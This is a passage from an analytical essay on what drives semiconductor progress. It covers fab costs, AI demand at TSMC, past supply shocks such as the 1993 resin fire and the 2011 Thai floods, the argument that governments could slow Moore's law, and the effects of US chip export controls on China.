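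More importantly, these figures don't prove that research caused the progress. Research spending, chip production and density all rose together for four decades, so these data have the same weakness as the data on cumulative production. If time alone improved chips, companies could have spent 18 times as much on research for no benefit and the graph would look the same. That is hard to believe in such a competitive industry, and differences between companies also count against it. Intel was slow to adopt EUV and fell years behind, while TSMC, which had just as much time, did not.

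Production and research also depend on each other. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay about how governments might restrict chipmaking, argues that if all research ended, fabs could still make their existing processes somewhat more efficient but would soon run out of improvements. If research continued without fabs, chips would be made by hand in small, expensive batches. This is a reason to distrust formulas in which production can make up for a complete absence of research, or the reverse. Under Wright's law, costs would keep falling forever at constant output, though ever more slowly, but without new designs they probably wouldn't.

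In a study of the chemical industry that Lafond and colleagues cite, costs followed cumulative production most closely for products on which the company had carried out specific research projects. This suggests that production can lead to progress by encouraging research, even if workers learn little on the factory floor. A company has more reason to improve a process when it expects to sell a lot of what the process makes.

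### Who pays

If progress depends on research and new chip factories (fabs), it also depends on customers who will pay for them, and the cost of a new fab has risen enormously. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. People often apply it to whole fabs, sometimes with a doubling time of three years.

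The rule has held only in some periods. By one calculation, it implied that a fab would cost $10 billion by 2003. VLSI Research put the actual figure at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s, partly because machines could by then process about twice as many wafers per hour. The cost of a new fab then rose from about $2 billion in 2004 to $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, and TSMC was planning one for $20 billion in 2017. That is a tenfold increase in 13 years, or a doubling about every four years. The essay projects a cost of more than $32 billion in 2028, which implies slower growth after 2017. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and the fabs differ in size.

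An expensive fab can still produce cheap chips if it makes enough of them. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process three million wafers before it becomes obsolete. At full capacity, the building and its equipment add about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer. If customers order only half as many wafers, that rises to about $13,300. Neither of the two laws includes this effect. Under Wright's law, costs can stop falling but can't rise, because cumulative production never goes down. In the wartime data, monthly output had almost no effect on cost, but many of the factories were running close to full capacity.

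Because of these fixed costs, only products that sell in very large numbers can justify the newest processes, and fewer companies can afford to offer them. About 20 manufacturers could make chips at 130nm, the leading process around 2001, but only five could at 22nm and 20nm a decade later.

AI now supplies much of the money for chipmaking. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026, 66% of its revenue came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI (TSMC, 2026). *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a New High* (Zheng, 2026) reports that this share rose to 68% in the third quarter, while phones brought in 21%. A year earlier, the shares were 57% and 30%.

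But HPC also includes processors for cheap PCs and game consoles, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, so 68% is an upper limit on AI's share. The growth in revenue gives a rough lower limit. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion over the year. At the reported shares, HPC accounted for about $13 billion of the increase, while phone revenue stayed at around $10 billion. PCs and consoles are unlikely to explain much of that growth. If nearly all of the HPC growth came from AI, AI supplies at least a quarter of TSMC's revenue, not counting what AI customers were already buying in 2025.

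AI's share of revenue from advanced chips is probably higher still. Processes at 7nm and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, and AI chips rarely use anything older. A third therefore seems a reasonable minimum. This is much more than AI's 12% share of advanced logic production in 2025, partly because AI's use of these processes has grown since then and partly because AI companies also pay TSMC for advanced packaging.

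For most of the industry's history, customers who had no interest in AI paid for better chips. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold increase in research up to 2014, when hardly anyone was buying chips for AI. They attribute the increase to chips being useful in so many products that demand grew fast enough to justify increasingly expensive research. PC buyers supported Intel's new processes for decades. Phone makers later did the same for TSMC, and Apple's phones were among the first products to use TSMC's 5nm process. Nvidia developed its GPUs for video games and earned more from gamers than from data centers until 2022.

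So progress doesn't require AI customers, but somebody has to pay for each new process, and companies delay when sales disappoint. In January 2014, during a slump in the PC market, Intel halted work on Fab 42 in Arizona, which it had called the world's most advanced high-volume chip factory. Intel had completed about $1 billion of construction and did not resume the project for three years.

Without AI demand, TSMC would find it hard to fund its current level of investment from sales to other customers. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. At the third-quarter rate, its sales outside HPC bring in about $60 billion a year, which would barely cover this even if wages, materials and research cost nothing. On average, analysts expect spending to rise to $75 billion in 2027, according to Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Earnings Call*. However, much of this money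 pays for additional capacity to serve AI customers, which TSMC wouldn't need without them.

Developing the next process would cost less than building all the fabs that AI now requires, and phone revenue still helps pay for it. Zheng reports that TSMC expects to double its 2nm output in 2027 and attributes the demand to phones as well as AI. If AI customers disappeared, phone and PC makers could probably still support new processes, but at longer intervals, because TSMC's phone revenue has been flat for a year while each new process costs more to develop than the last.

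## How a concentrated supply chain responds to accidents and shortages

As advanced chips have become more expensive to develop, fewer companies have been able to make them. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. In the 1990s more than 20 companies made memory chips on a significant scale. Booms and busts bankrupted many of them, and the three main survivors, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, are also the main makers of HBM.

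These five companies are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so four governments could regulate most of the production that AI chips depend on. TSMC is expanding outside Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona already makes 4nm chips, and the company plans five more. With this expansion, a local disaster would stop less of TSMC's output, but governments would still have only one company to regulate.

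### The case that governments could slow Moore's law

*Slowing Moore's Law*, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern first published in 2012, argues that governments could use this concentration to slow hardware progress. Gwern was interested in delaying computer emulations of human brains, but the argument applies to any software that needs a lot of computing power.

The first premise is that nearly all electronics depend on a few factories. In Gwern's 2012 account, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and well-known firms such as AMD and ARM only designed them. Leading-edge manufacturing has become more concentrated since then, so the premise is stronger now.

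Gwern argues that economies of scale cause the concentration. A leading fab's fixed costs are so high that smaller fabs would make much more expensive chips, so responding to regulation by building many small fabs would itself slow progress. Large fabs are also hard to hide, since they need special construction, a lot of water and as much as 65 megawatts of power.

Gwern's last premise is that nobody seriously tried to stop Moore's law during its sixty years of steady progress. The US government subsidized chip research because it saw computers as an advantage over the Soviet Union, and no major war reached Japan, Taiwan or the United States. This is a good reason not to treat the record as proof of resilience. It doesn't show that progress is fragile, and Gwern relies on accidents as evidence for that claim.

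Readers of the essay objected that markets repair this kind of loss. A shortage raises prices, which leads other factories to produce more and buyers to drop their less valuable uses. Investors replace lost factories as long as they expect a good return. Research continues, so prices should eventually return to their old trend. Soon after the 2011 floods in Thailand disrupted hard disk production, one critic applied this reasoning and saw no particular reason to expect disk prices in 2013 to be above the trend of the previous two decades.

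### The resin fire of 1993

On July 4, 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Niihama, Japan, cut off most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used to package memory chips. A newspaper report at the time put the factory's share at 60%, while an industry analyst later put it at over 90%. Speculators rushed to buy memory. In four weeks, the average price for immediate delivery rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. Large computer makers such as IBM and Apple, which usually bought under long-term contracts, paid an average of $55 when they needed extra chips, up from $37 in May.

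Chipmakers found plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week, and Sumitomo repaired the factory in a little over four months. Yet memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995, the longest shortage the market had known, and its price stopped falling from about 1993 to 1997. The memory analyst Jim Handy, whom Gwern quotes, says a mild shortage had begun before the fire and other factors prolonged it. His explanation is more convincing than the suggestion in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the fire had lasting effects, because a resin that chipmakers could replace within a week can hardly explain two years of scarcity.

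A smaller accident also supports the critics. In December 2010 a stoppage at one Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory by about 7.5% for that quarter, although the plant was back in full operation after two days. Even so, the average price of flash fell by about a third in 2011, according to figures that IBM researchers collected (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017, *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*).

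### The Thai floods of 2011

Hard disks record data magnetically on spinning platters. Kryder's law, named after the engineer Mark Kryder, is the observation that the cost of storing data on them falls exponentially. It falls mainly because manufacturers fit more data into the same area. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reports that they raised density from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. The online backup company Backblaze, which buys disks in bulk, says that a gigabyte cost over $1 million in 1981 and less than 5 cents in 2011 (Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*). The cost therefore halved about every 15 months over that period.

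In October 2011, floods in Thailand covered factories that assembled a large share of the world's hard drives. Thailand's share was about 40%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood*. Drive makers had encouraged suppliers to locate nearby so they could stock fewer parts, and many of the suppliers' factories flooded too, including one that made only the tiny air filters used inside drives.

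Output recovered within a year. Drive shipments fell 29% in the last quarter of 2011, according to Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012), which cites the research firm IHS. Western Digital, one of the two largest makers, produced its first drive 46 days after the flood and reached normal capacity a couple of months later. It restored about 80% of its damaged machines. Industry-wide shipments were back to normal by September 2012.

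Prices took longer to recover. The average drive cost $51 before the floods and $66 after. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2019) estimate that the floods raised the price per gigabyte by 30% or 73% while the disruption lasted, depending on whether they adjust for PC sales. Backblaze paid $130 for a 3-terabyte drive in September 2011 and $249 in November. Its average cost per gigabyte did not return to the September 2011 level of 4.4 cents until September 2013.

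Buyers did find substitutes, as the critics of Gwern's argument would expect. Backblaze switched brands and, when external drives were cheaper, bought those and removed them from their cases. Over two years it spent $2.31 million on drives. Buying the same kind as before would have cost $2.92 million. If prices had stayed on their old trend, it would have spent $1.78 million, so substitution saved it a little over half of the extra cost.

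But the old rate of decline never resumed. Gwern assumed that prices would stay above the old trend but start halving every year again, and predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014. It bought only 33. The critic who expected prices to be back on trend by 2013 was even further off. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what the pre-2010 trend implied, according to the blog post *patting myself on back* (2017).

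### Whether disks were slowing anyway

The floods can't explain all of that sevenfold gap, because disk technology had already begun to improve more slowly. The table shows figures from Fontana and colleagues. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

| Year | Drives shipped (millions) | Capacity shipped (exabytes) | Density (billion bits per square inch) | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 540 | 125 | 380 | 27.2¢ |
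| 2009 | 557 | 200 | 530 | 17.0¢ |
| 2010 | 652 | 330 | 635 | 10.0¢ |
| 2011 | 620 | 335 | 750 | 10.0¢ |
| 2012 | 577 | 380 | 750 | 10.0¢ |
| 2013 | 551 | 470 | 900 | 7.1¢ |
| 2014 | 564 | 549 | 900 | 6.1¢ |
| 2015 | 470 | 565 | 1,000 | 5.1¢ |
| 2016 | 425 | 693 | 1,100 | 3.9¢ |

Hard disk density grew 39% in 2009 but only 20% in 2010, the year before the floods. It then grew about 8% a year from 2011 to 2016, and was still growing at about that rate in IBM's latest figures, as reported in the blog post *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025). The floods stopped factories for only a few months, which would not explain over a decade of slow growth.

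A better explanation is that the next recording technology was very late. Heat-assisted recording warms a spot on the disk so that a drive can write smaller bits. Seagate demonstrated it 23 years before it came into use. In the meantime, the largest drives grew from 4 to 10 terabytes mainly because manufacturers increased the number of platters from four to seven or eight. Adding platters takes more material per drive and can't continue for long.

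*Disk Drive Mergers vs. Kryder's Law* (2011), a blog post from April of that year, also predicted the slowdown before the floods. That March and April, Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's disk business and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's, which would reduce the number of manufacturers from five to three. The post attributed the mergers partly to the unexpectedly high cost of the next recording technology, and predicted that this cost and manufacturers' higher profit margins would both slow the fall in prices.

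The evidence on prices just before the floods is mixed. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% in the two years to January 2011, from about 11 cents to 6, and reached 4.4 cents by September, so Kryder's law still held for this buyer. Across the industry, however, the average drive price in the quarter before the floods was almost the same as in 2010, and the average drive sold in 2011 held only 7% more data. This suggests that the price per gigabyte had nearly stopped falling, although the 7% may be low because the floods disrupted sales of larger drives late in the year.

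The mergers probably helped keep prices high after output recovered. In early 2012 the two largest makers had 85% of the market, and PC makers signed long-term contracts at prices about 20% above pre-flood levels (Supply Chain HQ, 2012). Both companies' gross margins rose from around 20% to around 30%, according to IEEE Spectrum. If costs were unchanged, that increase in margins would raise prices by 14%. At the old rate of progress, falling costs would have offset this in about three months, so higher margins explain only a small part of the gap in 2014.

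The mergers don't seem to have reduced research. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compared the three remaining manufacturers with companies that make flash storage. After the mergers, all three spent a larger share of their revenue on research than the comparison suggests they would have without them. Seagate improved on every measure of innovation in the study, but Western Digital's results were mixed. Chinese regulators had approved the mergers on condition that both companies keep research spending above set levels, but Seagate was already spending more than its minimum.

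Igami and Uetake reached a similar conclusion by simulating the industry under different merger rules. In their simulations, blocking every merger once six manufacturers remained produced only 3.5% more innovations than waiting until three remained.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the floods from that of the slower trend. From 2013 to 2016, the price per gigabyte fell about 18% a year. If it had fallen at that rate from 2010 onward, without the floods, a gigabyte would have cost 4.5 cents in 2014. It cost 6.1 cents, or 35% more. If the price had instead fallen 40% a year, roughly the rate before 2010, a gigabyte would have cost 1.3 cents. On a logarithmic scale, the slower trend accounts for about 80% of the gap between 1.3 and 6.1 cents. The floods and the higher margins account for the other 20%, equivalent to about 18 months of lost progress at the slower rate. If the trend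 slowed later than 2010, the floods' share would be larger.

So the floods reduced output for less than a year and raised prices for about two years, but had no visible effect on the growth of density. Disk makers never made up the 18 months. Prices kept falling, but much more slowly than before the floods, by about 15% a year from 3.3 cents per gigabyte in 2017 to 1.4 cents in November 2022, according to Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

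### Shortages caused by demand

The chip shortage of 2021 began with a bad forecast by carmakers. Early in the pandemic, they expected a slump and canceled chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, carmakers couldn't get it back. Unfinished cars worth tens of thousands of dollars each sat outside factories because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021.

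The shortage turned into a surplus within about two years, and by 2023 memory makers were losing money. Technical progress continued, with TSMC introducing its 3nm process that year. But the surplus left manufacturers wary of expanding, which contributed to the chip shortage of 2026.

Memory prices have risen far more in the current shortage, which no accident caused, than they did after the Sumitomo fire. The price of some DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose by over 600% in 2025, and the price of flash by over 300%. AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. HBM makes the shortage worse because it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers are investing more, but the chief executive of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

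Much of the shortage has fallen on buyers of phones and PCs. Industry analysts expected the PC market to shrink by 11% in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13%, while the output of AI chips kept growing. Hard disks have also been in short supply. In 2025 companies had to wait more than a year for high-capacity drives, as AI increased demand in an industry that had reportedly added little capacity in a decade. Western Digital announced price increases on all its drives.

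AI companies can usually outbid other buyers. If governments limited the total production of memory or advanced processors to slow AI but let the market allocate the chips, phone and PC makers would probably lose supply before AI companies did.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers use helium to cool chips during production and have no affordable substitute. Qatar normally produces about 30% of the world's supply. Iran, at war with Israel and the United States, has severely restricted Qatar's exports by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and its strikes have damaged Qatar's infrastructure (St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Russia imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its own supply, and China temporarily banned exports in July (Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*).

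Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, including helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao (2026), *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Yet by mid-July the United States had become the largest supplier of these gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

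No large drop in chip production has followed the helium shortage so far. A chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. SK Hynix said early in the year that it had enough helium in stock and several suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was well above the previous year's.

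The shortage is a harder test of the market than the Sumitomo fire because chipmakers had no substitute for the material. They got through at least the first several months by finding other sellers. But the shortage isn't over, and chipmakers relying on stockpiles could still run short.

### Why a ban differs from an accident

These episodes mostly support the critics' view of accidents. Companies replaced lost supplies within weeks or months, and in each case technical progress either continued or was slowing for other reasons. Gwern was partly right that the floods set back Kryder's law, since disk makers never recovered the lost time, but most of the later slowdown had other causes.

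None of this shows that the industry could get around a ban. After every accident, producers wanted to restore supply, and high prices helped them pay for it. Western Digital spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its recovery and recouped part of that by charging more for drives. Under a ban, high prices would still tempt people to break the rules, but companies could not legally respond by producing more.

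Buyers also need alternative suppliers. About 60% of drive assembly took place outside Thailand, and about 70% of the world's helium came from outside Qatar. But TSMC's competitors make only about 10% of the most advanced chips, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Western Digital restarted a flooded factory in 46 days, but a new fab takes years to build, even when its owner can buy all the equipment.

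Gwern's conclusion could still be right under the critics' reasoning. If investors rebuild because they expect a good return, then a lasting policy that removes that return should stop them. Accidents rarely deter investors, because they expect the disruption to end. A slowdown would deter them only if they believed that governments would maintain it for longer than a fab takes to pay for itself.

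## US chip export controls on China as a partial test

Since 2019, the United States and several allies have tried to hold back chipmaking in China, though no group of governments has tried to do so worldwide. The controls rely on the same few suppliers that a global slowdown would depend on. Unlike a fire or a flood, they are deliberate and have lasted for years, so Chinese companies have had to plan around them.

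### How the controls grew

The first denial concerned a single machine. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, which needed a Dutch license to deliver it. In 2019 the Dutch government let the license lapse under American pressure, and ASML has still not delivered an EUV machine to China. The main steps since then went in both directions:

| Date | Change | China's access |
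|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | The US restricts sales to Huawei, then stops foreign fabs that use American tools from making its chips | Tighter |
| October 2022 | The US restricts the best AI chips, advanced chipmaking tools and technical help from Americans | Tighter |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more tools, and the US restricts more AI chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Tighter |
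| April 2025 | The US requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| August 2025 | The US allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | The US agrees to let approved customers buy the better H200, for a 25% fee | Looser |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers | Tighter |

Huawei, a maker of phones and telecom equipment, also designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Besides restricting goods, the 2022 rules forced American toolmakers to withdraw the engineers who serviced their machines in advanced Chinese fabs. Japan and the Netherlands joined the following year. If they hadn't, their toolmakers could have taken over some of the lost American sales. Chinese fabs could still buy many older machines, including some that print with 193-nanometer deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which fabs used before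 EUV.

The rules for AI chips show how hard it is to write a limit that companies can't design around. US officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes, as Epoch AI does. The H100 scores about 15,800. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 2022 rule covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, and its engineers worked around the slower connections.

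A year later, the US dropped the connection test and added limits on the score per square millimeter of silicon. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under a limit of 2,400, and about 2.9 per square millimeter, just under a limit of 3.2.

Other gaps took longer to close. The US did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until 26 months after the first chip rules, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad for more than four years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires data centers to get a license to use controlled chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US sees a risk that buyers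 will pass them on.

### Access to foreign chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much the rules limited the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy. Under the January 2025 rules that chip was the H20, and Nvidia's B300 scored 23.6 times as high. Allowing the H200 would shrink the gap to 3.54×. The gap was the same under the original 2022 rule, because the H800, which that rule allowed, uses essentially the same processor as the H200.

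Both figures use the B300's 4-bit speed, which makes the gaps look larger. At 8 bits, they would be about 16× and 2.4×. Both figures also hold only if nobody evades the controls and no company beyond their reach sells a comparable chip.

The gap in value for money is smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar spent on the B300 buys 5.16 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as one spent on the H200. Epoch AI, using different prices, puts the H20's performance per dollar at about a seventh of the GB300's and a third of the H100's. It estimates that Chinese buyers spent roughly $18.5 billion on H20s from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. About $6 billion worth of H100s would have provided the same computing power. The H20 compares better for running trained AI models, because that often depends on memory bandwidth, and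 the H20's is slightly higher than the H100's.

US approval did not guarantee that Chinese buyers could get chips. H200 shipments were still held up in the spring of 2026, months after the US had agreed to allow them (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*). Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, it accounted for 55% of AI chips shipped in China, or 2.2 million of about 4 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. Bernstein analysts, who count the market differently, expected Nvidia's share to fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026 (Park, *The Great Decoupling*).

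US policy can't explain all of that fall. The Chinese government has also been pushing companies to buy domestic chips, which are supposed to cover up to 80% of demand, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's lost sales are therefore a poor measure of what the controls alone achieved.

Smuggling and foreign data centers have provided much of the computing power China could not buy openly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the AI computing power installed in the US with all that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. It estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 licenses would widen the gap in 2027 from 6× to 12×. This implies that about half of the computing power Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027 comes through channels the US could still try to close.

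### SMIC without EUV

The controls on tools matter more for a slowdown because they affect China's ability to make chips. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei. TSMC's N3P, the version of its 3nm process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that analysts who took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found that SMIC was still improving density but remained far behind in energy efficiency.

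SMIC makes these chips with DUV light and multiple patterning, which is slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes.

SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects that without EUV machines, SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of 5nm until at least the end of the decade. TSMC began mass-producing 5nm chips in 2020, so by 2030 SMIC could be about ten years behind in manufacturing.

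SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's designs suggest they are low. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because TSMC made many of the earlier ones, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Yield falls exponentially with area when defects are spread evenly, so if only 25% of the larger dies worked, about 43% of the smaller ones would. Huawei gets more working dies, but each has less computing power.

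Forecasters disagree about whether SMIC can make enough Ascend dies. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for 7nm and better to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. But Huawei isn't SMIC's only customer. By July 2026, 15 Chinese chip designers were competing for its limited 7nm capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

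### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to IDC's figure of 812,000, and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million much faster chips that year. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

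The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100 at 8-bit precision. Some reports place it above the H100, probably because its 4-bit speed is similar to the H100's 8-bit speed. At 4 bits, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. But if the better version of the 950 costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. By that estimate, Chinese buyers get better value from Huawei than they got from the H20.

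Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign parts. The 910C that analysts took apart contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. For 2026, Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's output by its source of memory:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
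| Other smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign HBM, and half use no HBM. The stockpile should run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that in October CXMT was preparing for larger production even though only 20% to 30% of its output was usable. CXMT would be unlikely to start production at such low yields if its customers had another supplier.

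Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia should also get more computing power from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would therefore produce about 1/200 as much computing power as Nvidia. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to narrow to 11×, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9×. Huawei would then produce about 1/100 as much computing power as Nvidia, so the overall gap would only have halved.

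Huawei will release the first version of the Ascend 960 in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei says that performance will double with each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain. Since SMIC's N+4 process provides only a factor of 1.2, larger dies and packages would have to provide most of the rest, and each chip would then use more of SMIC's scarce wafers.

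Huawei also makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack, though it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of transistors in 2030 to raise density without finer printing. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips two years before that, made on a much better process. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

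### Replacing ASML

China has made the least progress in lithography. Its companies did not begin producing their own immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water to get finer patterns, until July 2026 (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). They aim to make five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

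According to a Financial Times investigation summarized in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huawei now funds the companies involved and persuades fabs to try their machines. SMIC is testing the leading machine, whose lenses come from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the machine does use Zeiss lenses, China hasn't yet replaced one of the hardest parts of a machine whose technology is two decades old.

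EUV is much further away. China has a prototype machine, but it had made no chips by August. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have used sources of around 250 watts or more for years, and with a weak source each wafer takes much longer to print. A fab would also need mirrors, masks and a complete machine reliable enough to run all day. Epoch AI thinks domestic EUV machines are unlikely to be ready before 2030. ASML took more than 30 years to get from first experiments to products, but Chinese engineers already know which approach works.

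### A lasting gap or a second supply chain

Supporters of the controls see these figures as evidence of a lasting gap. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. It notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C only 60% as good as an H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite forecasts that Huawei's production will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is expanding faster.

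Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in 2025 that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete (Forrester, *Huawei Connect 2025*). China set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) state fund to invest in chips in May 2024. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and industry observers told the state-run Global Times that the shift to domestic chips was now irreversible, whatever the US did (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

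Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the gap will last. They point out that Britain tried to stop exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. This is a good reason to doubt that controls can hold a country back forever. But a slowdown could succeed by gaining even ten years, so how fast the technology spreads matters more than whether it eventually does.

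China can have its own supply chain and still be years behind, so the two views are partly compatible. They mainly disagree about what China would have done without the controls. China set up its first two national chip funds in 2014 and 2019, before the broad restrictions of 2022, so it would have invested heavily anyway. But while Nvidia had 90% of the market, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei. The controls probably most helped the parts of the industry that gained customers as a result, such as AI chip design and high-bandwidth memory.

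Huawei's production in 2027 will be a better test than anything so far, because the company should have used up its foreign stockpiles by then. If it makes well over 1% of Nvidia's output using only Chinese memory, the second supply chain is developing faster than Epoch AI expects. The date when a Chinese fab first sells chips made with a domestic EUV machine will matter even more. Sales before 2030 would suggest that denying China foreign EUV machines prompted it to develop a successful replacement, while continued failure into the mid-2030s would support the view that the gap will last.

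China's toolmakers have done much better in etching and in depositing thin layers of material than in EUV lithography, the technology China has been denied longest. If denial were the main cause of progress, we might expect EUV to have advanced fastest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because lithography is harder, but it counts against the idea that controls generally defeat themselves.

Current evidence suggests that the gap between American and Chinese computing power will last through at least 2030. After that, much depends on how quickly China's chip factories expand. Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict controls, the American lead in installed computing power in 2030 would range from 5× if China's expansion goes well to 17× if it goes badly.

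### How far the case carries over

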